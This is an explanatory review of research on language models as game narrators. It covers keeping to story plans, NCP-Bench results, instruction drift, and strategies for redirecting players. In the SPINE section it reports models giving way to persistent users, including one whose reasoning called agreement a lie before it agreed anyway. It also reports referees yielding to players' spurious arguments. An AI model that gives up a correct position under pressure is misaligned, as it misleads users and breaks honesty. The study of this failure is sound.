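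Players rate the story and comment on it, and between rounds of play a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, uses this feedback and the logs to rewrite the prompts. In the first scene, for example, a character called Fane would let the player leave only if they said a phrase such as "I accept your terms". A new instruction told the model to recognise any form of agreement, and "I'm in, let's escape together" then worked.

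Ten experienced players of role-playing games and two professional designers tested the system on nine scenes based on *Divinity: Original Sin 2*. They first compared the system without learning to a version that wrote each scene in a single step. On five-point scales, the structured system scored 0.5 points higher for both coherence and character consistency, but 0.2 lower for agency. Players gave it 4.1 for handling unexpected input, compared with 3.6 for the single-step version. In a second comparison, learning raised coherence from 3.9 to 4.2, consistency from 4.3 to 4.6 and agency from 3.3 to 3.5, although the increase in agency wasn't statistically significant at the usual level.

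The researchers also counted how many of the 12 players raised certain themes, but these counts are hard to trust because the structured system without learning appears in both comparisons with widely different results.

| Theme | Structured system, first comparison | Same system, second comparison | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that changed nothing | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Scenes that failed to end | 3 | 7 | 3 |
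| Endings that felt earned | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Characters who stayed consistent | 11 | 6 | 11 |

In the first set of counts, learning made no difference to three of the four themes. Sun and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so the modest changes in the ratings are better evidence. Learning also didn't stop Scene 7 from looping for two players who chose companions the script didn't cover, which is the kind of choice an adaptive story should handle.

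### When the plan stops being the creator's

Accommodation could also have rescued the pizza delivery. If the player says that the truck has stopped, the driver could give SpongeBob and Squidward a lift for a mile and then throw them out. This keeps the plan intact if the creator only needed them stranded, but loses the joke if the point was that the driver speeds up at the sight of SpongeBob's dance. A planner can't distinguish these cases unless the creator has written down what the scene is for.

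Lu and colleagues answer that the outline sets the boundary, so any story that fits it expresses the creator's intent. One of their participants wrote an outline meant to show that kindness is not always rewarded, then killed an ant and a hunter while playing it. A deer and a cat tried to stop the killing and died too. The system ended with a monologue that made the player reflect on this, and the dead animals became the example of unrewarded kindness. The participant called the system "smart", and the story did keep its moral. But many different stories can fit the same moral, and a creator who cared about what happened to the ant might not think this one expressed their intent.

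Elsewise suggests another approach, in which creators shape an open story by ruling out what they don't want. The participant who complained about endless play said they had started to think about "restricting the possibilities". This works for the stories that turn up in the sample. Another participant was content to treat surprising stories as outliers, but with thousands of players, some will get an outlier as their whole experience of the story. The problem grows if the system can invent new kinds of action during play. One of the managers that Clerc and colleagues compared does this whenever a player's proposal matches nothing in the design.

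Sun and colleagues rely on the scripted scenes to bring the story back, but their learning step can also change the creator's material. In their example, players find Fane inconsistent, and the model adds an instruction that he is "fiercely loyal to his village". The script presents Fane as an undead scholar who wants to recover his memories, and the published scene summaries mention no village. The edit might well make him more consistent, and players might rate him more highly, but none of the three ratings that guide the learning measures whether he is still the character the creator wrote. The Dejaboom! designers would have decided for themselves whether to add the village, and a learning system could give its creator the same choice by holding each edit until the creator approves it.

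## Why models depart from the plan over long conversations

A model can follow a plan for five turns and depart from it by the fortieth, no matter how much freedom the plan allows. Researchers explain this in different ways, and each explanation suggests a different remedy.

Suppose the plan says that the player can't read a letter in a locked study until a caretaker shows her another way in, but the model lets her read it at once. One explanation is that the letter was in the prompt, so the model used its contents too early. Bang and colleagues based SNAP on this explanation, and it leaves later material out of the prompt.

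The model may also lose track of what is true because, as Ma and colleagues point out, it has no explicit record of the facts. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) adds that contradictions build up in a game when the model can declare any change to the world unchecked. The remedy is to keep a record of the facts outside the model.

A model may also show instruction drift, in which a rule given at the start has less and less influence as the conversation grows. The obvious remedy is to repeat the rule.

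Finally, the model may track the key's location correctly but still accept the player's false claim that she has it. A creator who suspects this would want a separate judge to rule on each claim before the narrator writes, as SENNA's Examiner does.

### How NCP-Bench tests a narrator

The most direct evidence on these causes comes from NCP-Bench, the film test that Ma and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. NCP stands for "narrative commitment preservation". The test measures how long a model keeps to a plan and records what kind of error ends each run.

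In each of the 100 stories, the player takes the part of one character, such as Tony Stark in *Iron Man*. Models drafted a specification for each story and experts corrected it. It has three parts:

- The initial facts are short statements that are true at the start, about 17 per story. They include things the character doesn't know yet.
- The commitments are fixed rules, about 12 per story. An invariant must stay true for part of the story (the player remains undercover until exposed). An ordering puts one event before another (the betrayal comes after the alliance). An achievement must happen for the run to succeed (the player obtains the evidence).
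- The reference trajectory lists the main plot steps in order, about 15 per story. Each step has an event that starts it and a lasting change that completes it, and both must happen before the story moves to the next step.

The model under test is the narrator. On every turn, its prompt includes the conversation, the current facts, and the commitments. Its instructions are to treat advancing the current plot step as the highest priority and not to accept facts the player made up.

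Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acts as the player. It sees only the conversation and has instructions to be difficult without leaving the story, for example by accusing someone too early or trying to reach a later scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash also audits each reply. A run ends at the first confirmed conflict, when all achievements are complete, or after 100 turns.

### A turn with a locked-away key

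For example, a story plan might place a letter in a locked study, with the only key inside, and require the player to get the caretaker's help before reading the letter. The player then types, "I already took the key yesterday. I unlock the study and read the letter."

The auditor first lists any new facts in the narrator's reply, but doesn't record them yet. It then checks whether the reply conflicts with the facts, the commitments or the player's input. If it finds a conflict, a second check reviews that finding to catch false alarms.

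| Narrator's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The key turns, and you sit down to read the letter. | Fact conflict and commitment conflict. The run ends. |
| Rain beats against the windows, and a clock strikes nine. | Player-input conflict, because the reply ignores what she did. The run ends. |
| You find only a train ticket in your pocket. Through the keyhole, you can see the key on the desk. | No conflict. The run continues. |

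After the third reply, the auditor could add to the ledger that the player has seen the key on the desk. It wouldn't record her claim to have taken the key as a fact, because its instructions distinguish what someone says from what is true. The plot step also stays the same because the caretaker hasn't appeared, so the narrator has protected the plan without advancing it.

### Lasting longer without getting further

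Ma and colleagues ran six models through all 100 stories.

| Model | Average turns | Plot steps reached | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Ignored player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.92 | 9.94% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.80 | 10.57% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.76 | 13.16% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.88 | 15.40% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.87 | 12.07% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
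| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.88 | 10.26% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

The last three columns give the share of runs that ended with each kind of conflict. Some rows add up to more than 100% because one reply can cause several kinds.

Long conversations may break the plan mainly because they contain more chances to break it. GPT-5.2 did best, with 42% of its runs intact after 20 turns. If the risk were constant, that would mean a failure rate of about 4% per turn and an average run of about 23 turns. The actual average was 33, so the runs that got past turn 20 must have failed less often per turn after that, probably because easier stories make up more of the surviving runs. These averages give no sign that each turn is riskier than the last.

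Fact conflicts ended 40% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. Nearly every run ended in some kind of conflict, so these percentages reflect which error came first, not how often a model made it. Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-235B had almost the same percentage, but Kimi's runs lasted three turns on average and Qwen's lasted 17. Instruction drift can't explain much of Kimi's result, because drift had hardly any time to develop.

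A model can avoid contradictions for a long time without following the plan. For example, a narrator can keep denying the player the key but never bring in the caretaker. GPT-5.2 lasted longest but reached only 9.94% of the plot steps, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted half as long and reached 15.40%. In *Iron Man*, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns and Qwen3-235B failed on turn two, but both reached just one of the 13 steps.

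The task is possible, at least for a person who knows it well. One of the researchers narrated *Iron Man* against the same kind of difficult player and got through all 13 steps in 19 turns, with every achievement complete and no conflicts.

### What the errors looked like

Some errors look like failures to track the facts. In the *Alien* story, the ledger listed Dallas as on the bridge. The narrator put him in a doorway and said he wasn't on the bridge, without explaining how he had moved. In an *Indiana Jones* story, an inflated raft was later described as deflated.

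But the narrator had the ledger in its prompt and still didn't apply it. Ma and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible, because learning to predict the next word doesn't explicitly penalise a contradiction that reads fluently. A creator therefore needs both an accurate record in the prompt and a way to reject replies that contradict it. NCP-Bench's auditor could do this if it made the narrator try again instead of ending the run.

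Other errors seem to come from a model's prior knowledge of the film. According to the ledger for *Zombieland*, Tallahassee hadn't met Columbus yet, but the narrator described them as several days into a drive together. In *Toy Story*, the narrator mentioned Buzz Lightyear before Woody had heard of him. Both films are famous, so the model could have learned about these relationships in training. The auditor still counts the *Zombieland* error as a fact conflict, so the number of fact conflicts doesn't measure how often a model loses track.

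Giving way to the player doesn't explain every error either. In *From Russia with Love*, the player sent a message, but the narrator overrode him and wrote that he had deleted it unsent.

### A cooperative player and a model with memory

Two further experiments, both with GPT-4o-mini as the narrator, help separate the causes. The first replaced the difficult player with a cooperative one who followed the story. The average run length rose from 22.16 to 46.08 turns, and the number of runs that reached the 100-turn limit rose from three to 19. The second was the comparison with HiAgent, whose summaries reduced commitment conflicts but also led it to ignore the player more often.

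The runs differed in length, so the table gives conflicts per 100 turns, calculated from the published percentages and average lengths.

| Conflicts per 100 turns | Fact | Commitment | Ignored player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult player | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Cooperative player | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Difficult player, with HiAgent | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

With a cooperative player, the rate of commitment conflicts fell to about a sixth of the rate with a difficult one, which supports the idea that models break commitments largely because players push them to. But a difficult player also makes the story more complicated, so some of the extra conflicts may be due to confusion rather than giving in to the player. The rate of fact conflicts fell by only about half, and 81% of the cooperative runs still ended in a conflict of some kind. Many contradictions therefore arise when nobody is trying to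 cause them, which fits better with models losing track than with players pushing them.

A larger share of the cooperative runs ended with ignored input (18%, up from 13%). The longer runs are enough to explain the increase, since the rate per turn fell. Ma and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that cooperative players give the narrator more to acknowledge.

Shortening the transcript with HiAgent nearly eliminated commitment conflicts, which fits the idea that a long transcript crowds out the rules of the story. It had much less effect on fact conflicts. It also didn't improve plot progress, since HiAgent reached 15.68% of the plot steps and plain GPT-4o-mini reached 16.64%. Two runs of plain GPT-4o-mini with the difficult player completed all the achievements, but no run with HiAgent or with the cooperative player did.

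### How much depends on the auditor

To see whether the results depended on the auditor, Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with three different ones.

| Auditor | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Ignored player | Plot steps reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60% | 26% | 13% | 16.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 32% | 11% | 10.57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 41% | 15% | 7.67% |

All three auditors found fact conflicts most often and cases of ignored input least often. They disagreed much more about progress, where the highest figure is more than twice the lowest. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as narrators. The same auditor judged both narrators, so comparing them is still fair, but the exact percentages mean little on their own.

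Human experts also reviewed 100 final results for GPT-4o-mini and disputed four, all borderline fact conflicts. This suggests that the auditor rarely ends a run without good reason. It is weaker evidence that the auditor catches every contradiction, since a missed one would let the run continue.

### Instructions that fade

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives a simple example of instruction drift. A model told to begin every reply with the letter r did so on the first turn but had stopped by the fourth, as its own replies pushed the instruction further back in the context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, that the opening instruction gets a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates. One study it cites found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation.

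In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured the effect over 50 turns. They collected 1,446 instructions from real conversations, such as a demand that all responses be snarky, and tested 11 models. SEQUOR scores every turn separately, so a falling score means that later turns are worse, whereas NCP-Bench's survival figures can only fall, because the test stops at the first error.

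Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when models received one instruction at the start, and by 38% when they received three. When the three instructions came one at a time, accuracy fell by 63%, partly because the last reply had to satisfy three instructions and the first only one.

In another version, the researchers replaced the instruction every ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, and then fell more steeply than it had at the start. A long transcript therefore doesn't prevent a model from following a new instruction. How many turns ago the instruction was given seems to matter more. A system that gives the model a new plan for each scene, as SNAP does, may benefit because the plan is recent as well as because of what it leaves out.

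Repeating an instruction often gets a model to follow it again. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model exceeded its word limit on the second and third turns and returned to it after a reminder on the fourth. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of this research, reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%.

*DIAL* (2026) describes a more technical remedy, which adjusts the model's internal state each time it produces a token (a small piece of text). On the tenth turn of a conversation, this method scored 0.75 overall, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary prompt. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a creator who rents a commercial model doesn't normally have.

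These studies mostly concern style and format, but following a story plan also requires keeping track of earlier events. A model can check whether a reply is snarky from that reply alone, but it has to look back through the story to check whether the caretaker has already appeared. NCP-Bench's narrator receives the commitments again on every turn and still breaks them. Repeating the plan is easy and probably worthwhile, but it won't be enough by itself.

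### Giving way despite having the right answer

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models hold a correct position against a persistent user. A model played a user who held a false belief and made a new argument for it on every turn, for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions contained factual errors, and another contained stereotypes. The model under test was counted as failing once it stated the false belief as true in its own voice.

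| Model | Accepted a false fact within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Accepted a stereotype within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

A few of these models got the fact wrong from the start between 2% and 8% of the time. The rest of the failures came after a correct answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro kept giving the correct answer, that they detect metal, until turn 12. Its written reasoning on that turn described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply agreed with the user and left the correction out.

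Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed, so a better memory wouldn't help in these cases. Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic, weakening the model's position on 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 26.2% of turns overall.

The models resisted stereotypes much better than false factual claims. Tang and colleagues think this is because safety training penalises agreeing with a stereotype, while no similar training teaches a model to maintain an ordinary fact. The location of a key in a story is an ordinary fact that is also invented, so a model may be even less likely to maintain it.

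A player can get an undeserved success in fewer than 25 turns. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as referees in a horror role-playing game. The models had to decide whether an action needed a dice roll or would succeed automatically. Each judgement took a single turn, and the prompt contained the true situation.

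The referees were wrong 3.6% of the time on average when players stated their actions plainly. The error rate rose to 9.6% when players claimed expertise, and to 17% when they gave a plausible but irrelevant reason, such as being able to climb a wall easily because its bricks have rough edges. Nearly all the mistakes favoured the player, and the referees almost never demanded an unnecessary roll.

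That is a problem for the proposed remedy, because a judge that is a language model can also yield to the player's argument. A judge should do better if it never sees that argument. For example, one model could reduce the player's line to the action alone, "the player unlocks the study", and the judge could then check that against the record. None of these studies tested this.

Studies differ on whether pressure becomes more effective as a conversation goes on. In SPINE, GPT-5.6 Terra gave way on 25 of the 100 factual questions in the first five turns. It had not given way on 42 questions by the end of turn 20, and it gave way on seven of these in the next five turns, a lower rate. But *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found most critical failures in the second half of conversations. The paper suggests that models favour replies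 that fit the latest exchange over rules that cover the whole conversation.

### Secrets that colour the story

Zhang found strong support for the idea that models see too much: characters repeated secrets they couldn't have known. In the four models Zhang tested for persistence, characters still used the secret in most cases after four unrelated exchanges, with net use between 51 and 71 points. For speech in a foreign language, net use rose by 15.6 points over those exchanges.

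A secret can also affect a story without appearing in it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked them to write a short story without mentioning it or hinting at it. The word never appeared in the stories. A second copy of the model then had to pick which of two stories went with a given word. Claude Opus 4.6 picked correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a character finding a slender stringed instrument.

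Stronger instructions to avoid a concept mostly made the model's writing hint at it through its opposite. When Opus was told to avoid anything associated with "patience", it wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and drives too fast. If a creator's prompt names the murderer, the model might therefore make that character seem slightly sinister, or suspiciously innocent, from the first scene.

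This effect is probably weaker in a planned scene than in a free story, because a detailed plan leaves fewer choices for the secret to influence. Most of the models leaked little or nothing in five-paragraph essays, which have a fixed structure, and none leaked anything in short jokes.

Neither study can explain the *Alien* error, which involved no secret. The evidence therefore suggests that different errors have different causes. Leaving later events out of the prompt prevents some premature disclosures, but it does not stop the narrator from moving Dallas off the bridge or accepting an imaginary key.

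### Whether stronger models reduce the problem

The NCP-Bench scores don't show how today's best models perform. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and several generations have followed. Related tests of later models give mixed results.

Secrets in the prompt show the clearest improvement, since all but one of the commercial models Zhang tested rarely leaked them. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which leaked the foreign speech at 26 points with little reasoning and at 3 points with a lot. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. In the open-weight Qwen3.5 family, the leak grew from 13.9 points in the smallest model to 82.7 in one about ten times larger. Holtzman and West saw the same trend in two other families, where small models rarely or never leaked the secret and larger ones leaked it more than 80% of the time. A model probably can't leak a secret unless it is capable enough to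 connect that secret with the scene.

Instruction drift also seems weaker in better models. The best model in SEQUOR, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% of its accuracy with a single instruction, less than half the average. *IHBench* (2026) tested voice agents on structured tasks. On average, the odds of success fell by about 3% with each turn, and they fell fastest in open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2 didn't decline.

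Models have improved less steadily at resisting persuasion. Among the referees that Chen and colleagues tested, GPT-5 was wrong 14.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 18.2%, and GPT-5.5 7.2%. Claude Sonnet also got worse between versions 4.5 and 4.6 before improving in version 5. The best referee was DeepSeek-V3.2, which was wrong only 2.5% of the time and was older than most of its rivals. Creators can't assume that a newer model will be harder to persuade, and should test it again with a player who claims to have the key.

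## Ways of turning a player back to the story

A model that doesn't accept the player's claim to have the key still has to respond to it, and a clumsy response can annoy the player even if it keeps the story on plan. A good redirection acknowledges what the player did, gives a reason within the story for what happens, and leaves the player something to do next.

Some failed replies in NCP-Bench, the film test, show why acknowledgement and reasons matter. In the *Casino Royale* story, the player shouted and pointed out an attendant and a driver to security. The narrator wrote that both had vanished, leaving the player pointing at nothing. In *Predator*, the player set off a ship's self-destruct sequence and activated its escape pod. The narrator wrote that the sequence had halted to await confirmation and that the pod was still dormant, but never explained why neither had worked. In the prompt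 for their narrators, Ma and colleagues suggest blocking such actions with obstacles, other characters, or time or physical limits.

A reply can also acknowledge the player and give a reason but still leave them stuck. The developers of ChatRPG v3, the text game that runs on SENNA, told its narrator not to write "You need a key to enter the tower". They recommended describing a tall, locked iron gate, with scratches on the stone that suggest others have tried to get in. This description has more atmosphere, but it doesn't mention the key, the one thing the player could look for.

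### SNAP's three steps

Bang and colleagues give SNAP's dialogue agent a routine for off-plan turns: acknowledge the remark, answer it briefly, and steer back to the current objective. In their example, Squidward has just told SpongeBob to get on the boat when the player suggests a taxi. His one-sentence reply covers all three steps:

- Acknowledge: he talks about the taxi instead of repeating his order.
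- Answer briefly: Mr. Krabs wouldn't want to spend the extra money.
- Redirect: that leaves them stuck with the boat.

The answer works because Mr. Krabs is already known to be stingy. If Squidward had said that the town has no taxis, he would have invented a fact that a later scene might contradict. A short answer also helps, since a long speech about taxis would give the player more to argue with.

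The player can still offer to pay, and Squidward then has to find another reason or accept the taxi. A physical obstacle would be harder to get around (perhaps only boats can reach the customer's house), but the model shouldn't make one up, because that would also be a new fact. A creator who expects the question could write the obstacle into the plan.

Bang and colleagues had 23 students play this scenario with both SNAP and plain GPT-4o. Players commented that SNAP brought them back to the story when they went off-topic, while plain GPT-4o followed their diversions and lost track of the plot. But SNAP also had its plan and its cells, so the comments don't show how much the three steps contributed.

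### One action, six replies

*Narrative Adherence in LLM-driven Games* (2025), the student project that introduced ChatRPG v3, draws six strategies for redirecting players from game design and the habits of human game masters.

The locked study example shows how they differ. The player needs the caretaker's help before she can read the letter, but the player types, "I kick down the study door."

| Strategy | How it works | Possible reply |
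|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | Refuses without giving a reason | The door does not budge. |
| More information | Adds a fact or hint that points to a better option | The door is solid oak, and your kick barely marks it. A trail of plaster dust leads from the wall beside it to the caretaker's room. |
| Illusion of choice | Brings about the same event whatever the player chooses | The noise echoes through the house. The caretaker comes around the corner with a lamp and asks what you're looking for. |
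| Character influence | Has another character warn, object or plead | Your sister grabs your arm. "You'll wake everyone. Let's ask the caretaker. He's worked here for forty years." |
| Humour | Makes a joke of the failed attempt | You bounce off the door and land in the umbrella stand. "One point to the door," says your sister. "Shall we try the caretaker?" |
| In-world consequences | Lets the action have its natural results | The lock holds, but the noise wakes the butler, who confiscates your lamp. Now you'll have to find the caretaker in the dark. |

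The choice is an illusion because the caretaker would have turned up even if the player had gone to the kitchen, but the reply alone doesn't show this.

### What game masters and players preferred

Five experienced game masters ranked the six strategies. The developers then tested the top three, along with flat denial as a baseline, on the 12 people who had just played the brewery adventure.

They returned each player to three saved scenes, explained where the story was supposed to go, and asked the player to derail it. In one scene, players tried to get past a puzzle without solving it. In another, they tried to deal with the giant spider in a way the story plan didn't cover, and in the last, they behaved badly towards Thistlewhip, the friendly wizard in the jar. The game offered four replies each time, one per strategy. Players picked their favourite and rated how appropriate each reply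 was, meaning how well it fitted the tone, kept them immersed and kept the story flowing.

| Strategy | Game masters' average rank (1 is best) | Players' votes, out of 36 | Players' average rating (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information | 1.2 | 8 | 1.67 |
| Character influence | 2.4 | 10 | 1.94 |
| In-world consequences | 2.4 | 18 | 2.19 |
| Illusion of choice | 4.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
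| Humour | 5.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Flat denial | 5.0 | 0 | −2.03 |

Game masters and players both disliked flat denial, but they disagreed about the best strategy. Four of the five game masters put information first, while players gave half of their votes to consequences and only eight to information.

The lead for consequences looks less secure when the results are split by scene. The table below shows the average rating, with the number of votes in brackets.

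| Scene | Flat denial | More information | Character influence | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | −1.83 (0) | 1.66 (4) | 1.25 (2) | 2.25 (6) |
| Spider | −1.75 (0) | 1.92 (2) | 2.33 (5) | 2.25 (5) |
| Thistlewhip | −2.50 (0) | 1.42 (2) | 2.25 (3) | 2.08 (7) |

Character influence rated slightly higher than consequences in two of the three scenes and came second overall only because it did badly in the puzzle scene. The developers note that the other two scenes had relevant characters present, and one player found it unnatural when an "inner voice" gave the advice instead of a person. The low puzzle rating may therefore show only that this strategy needs a character present to give the advice.

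In the Thistlewhip scene, players rated the two strategies almost equally but preferred consequences by seven votes to three. They may have found both replies fitting but enjoyed the one with consequences more.

### How reliable the ranking is

The firmest result is that players dislike flat denial. Denial did worst in every scene, and its ratings were significantly lower than those of each other strategy (p < 0.001). However, the developers deliberately left out any explanation, and players complained about that as much as about the refusal. One said, "There was no description or anything". The study didn't test a refusal with a good reason attached, so the result applies only to unexplained refusals.

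The order of the other three strategies is much less certain. The 36 votes came from only 12 people, so one player who loved a strategy could add three votes to its total. Oddly, consequences scored significantly higher than character influence, which was 0.25 points behind, but not significantly higher than information, which was 0.52 points behind. The developers say their statistical method compares ranks instead of raw averages, which could explain this. Still, an order that depends on the method of analysis is a weak basis for choosing between strategies.

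The developers recommend choosing the strategy to suit the situation: information when players are exploring, characters in social scenes, and consequences for major deviations. The advice is sensible, and several players suggested something similar in interviews. But neither statistical test found that the best strategy depended on the scene, so support for the recommendation comes mainly from the interviews. With 12 players, the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

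All the players also found the replies in this session more natural than those in the full game, where the model chose or mixed strategies by itself. But in this session they picked their favorite of four replies, which would probably improve anyone's opinion of the game.

A bigger limitation is that the study measured how players felt about a reply, not whether it brought them back to the story. A player might love a reply and still stay off-topic. To test whether replies bring players back, the developers could randomly assign each player one type of reply and count the turns before the next planned event. They would also need players who had gone off-topic on their own, because people asked to derail a story already know where it is supposed to go.

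### A vision instead of a consequence

The developers defined the consequences strategy as letting a disruptive action happen and have logical results. In their example, a player who robs a character ends up blacklisted. In the test, however, the game often showed players a vision of what would happen and then returned them to the moment before they acted. For the study door, the reply might have been:

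> You picture the door giving way. The whole household comes running, and somebody throws the letter on the fire before you can reach it. You blink, and you're still in the corridor with the door in front of you.

This method refuses the player's action but previews it in a vision. One player liked being able to do "the funny stuff in my vision" even though the game still denied the action. Another said, "I feel like it plays with my idea and builds on it". Unlike a flat denial, the vision shows players that their ideas are taken seriously. It also leaves the plan intact because nothing in the story has changed.

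A lasting consequence is riskier for the creator. If the player robs the only merchant who sells something the plan needs, the blacklisting could make the story impossible to finish. Before allowing it, the system would have to check later events, as a planner does when it repairs a broken plan. The votes for consequences don't show that players would be equally happy with a real blacklisting for the rest of the game.

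The change may also explain part of the disagreement between the two groups. The game masters ranked general strategies, and if they had the developers' definition in mind, they were thinking of lasting consequences. A game master has to keep track of those for the rest of the session, whereas a hint is useful at almost any moment and needs no follow-up. The players judged single replies, and a dramatic vision is probably most impressive the first time.

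Visions can also give away secrets. If the player pictures herself reading the letter, the model has to reveal the letter's contents or invent something that the real letter will contradict. The household's reaction is safer to show than anything inside the study.

### When a plain refusal is right

A clear "no" is often the best answer when a player says something false about the story world, such as that the truck has stopped. A gentler reply than Squidward's, such as "Let's hope he gives us a lift", would leave it unclear whether the truck had stopped, and the next few turns might continue as if it had. Squidward also gives a reason for his refusal by describing what the truck actually did.

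Players also accept refusals that follow from a rule they already know. In the full playthrough, one player whose character could only do low-level magic tried to summon a fire giant. The game refused, and the player called that "fair enough". The developers recommend using flat denials only in rare cases that involve a rule like this, and giving at least a brief justification.

They also told the narrator to firmly deny attempts to skip major plot points, which seems too broad. A firm denial suits a player who asks to jump to the ending, since no character could sensibly respond to that. But many attempts to skip ahead are good ideas that come too early, like using Iron Man's gadgets to avoid capture. The narrator should take those ideas seriously and respond with an obstacle within the story.

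An early refusal can also save the player wasted effort. In Harris's castle siege, where the sword keeps missing the lord, it would be kinder to make clear before the siege begins that the lord can't be killed, perhaps by having an ally insist on taking him alive. Each miss is gentler than a refusal, but repeated misses encourage the player to keep trying something that can never work.

A badly worded refusal can have the same effect. One player said flat denial "makes me want to do the bad thing more".

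### Whether illusion of choice deceives players

Game designers also call the illusion of choice the "quantum ogre". The player comes to a fork in a corridor, and the same ogre is waiting whichever way they go. The game masters disagreed about this strategy more than any other, ranking it anywhere from second place to last place. They valued it for keeping the story moving, but some felt it could take away real agency.

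Whether moving the ogre is deceptive depends largely on what the player knew when choosing. If the two corridors look identical, the player is only guessing, so moving the ogre takes nothing from them. But suppose the player has questioned a villager, learned that the ogre lives on the left, and gone right to avoid it. If the ogre is there anyway, the game has cancelled a decision that the player worked for. It has also made the villager's information false, which could be a contradiction as well as a trick.

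Players who choose a written adventure arguably agree to follow a story, but that doesn't clearly include agreeing to choices that only look real. Several players in the ChatRPG v3 study said some steering was part of the deal, and one explained that a human game master probably wouldn't allow something really unexpected either. However, they were talking about limits they could see.

The developers dropped this strategy before the player test, so it has no ratings. Ratings from a single playthrough wouldn't be enough to judge it, because players who never notice the trick can't object to it. A fairer test would tell players about the trick afterwards, or let them replay the scene and take the other corridor. Players who compare notes online will also discover it.

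A creator can avoid most of the problem by moving only things whose location the player doesn't know. In the study example, the caretaker can turn up in the corridor or the kitchen, as long as nobody has told the player where he is. If she has just watched him leave for the village, he needs a reason to be back.

### When the player tries again

All these strategies get worse with repetition. A player in the ChatRPG v3 study complained that the game responded to actions it didn't want "by repeating what it said". Another said that several flat denials in a row made them feel they weren't getting anywhere. Players also criticised information that only restated the situation and warned that visions could become formulaic or melodramatic. The comparison showed one reply of each kind per scene, so it couldn't measure how quickly each strategy gets worse when repeated.

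Ma and colleagues used a prompt with a useful rule for this. Every turn must add new visible information or change the situation. If the player asks for a taxi again, Squidward could point out that the pizza is getting cold and climb into the boat, rather than mention Mr. Krabs's money a second time. If the player still refuses to move, Mr. Krabs could come out and demand to know why they haven't left. Each reply keeps the same plan but makes it a little harder for the player to stay put.

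*DiaryPlay* (2025) describes a system that lets the player stray for as long as they like. The system turns a short account of someone's day into a small playable scene. In one example, the player is Kelly, who cooks with her friend Julie and then has dinner with Julie and another friend, Jack. When it's time to eat, a dining chair glows. If the player goes off to clean a bookshelf, a thought bubble reads "Time to enjoy a meal!" If the player tells Jack she wants to skip dinner, he says dinner is important and suggests they eat together. Meanwhile, Jack and Julie find other things to do and don't start without her.

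Jack's reply hardly gives a reason, but that's acceptable in this scene. Nothing bad happens if dinner is late, and the player has already read the story in a caption, so the reminder doesn't reveal anything. Such direct reminders would give too much away in a mystery, and a story in which a letter burns at midnight couldn't wait indefinitely for the player to return to the plot.

In ChatRPG v3, SENNA's Examiner, which rules on each action, may respond to a player who keeps attempting something game-breaking by letting the attempt go ahead with harmful consequences. Under the narrator's instructions, these consequences can end the game. This prevents an endless standoff, and a player who has ignored several warnings has little reason to call the result unfair. But it could also teach players that they will get their way if they ask often enough. The consequence therefore has to set the player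 back without giving them what they wanted. If the player keeps kicking the study door, the butler could lock her in her room for the night, and the caretaker could find her there in the morning.

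## Whether more control means less freedom for the player

Locking the player in her room for the night protects the plan, but it also stops her from doing anything else that evening. Designers often treat this as a general rule, and the argument for it has three steps:

1. At each point in a story, either the player or the experience manager decides what happens next.
2. Whenever the manager decides, it replaces a choice the player would have made.
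3. Freedom consists of choices that take effect, so more control leaves the player with less freedom.

The argument that more control means less freedom fails if a manager can act without taking the player's turn, or if players judge their freedom by something other than how often they get their way. Testing it therefore takes two kinds of evidence. Measured agency is the share of a player's actions that the system accepts, which software can count. Felt agency is how free players say they were, so assessing it requires human players.

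### Four measures of a session

Clerc and colleagues measure control and freedom separately. They describe the story world as a set of facts, such as (wolf, alive, true) or (wolf, inRoom, forest). Anything that happens is an operation, which requires certain facts to be true, then removes some facts and adds others:

new world = (old world − removed facts) + added facts

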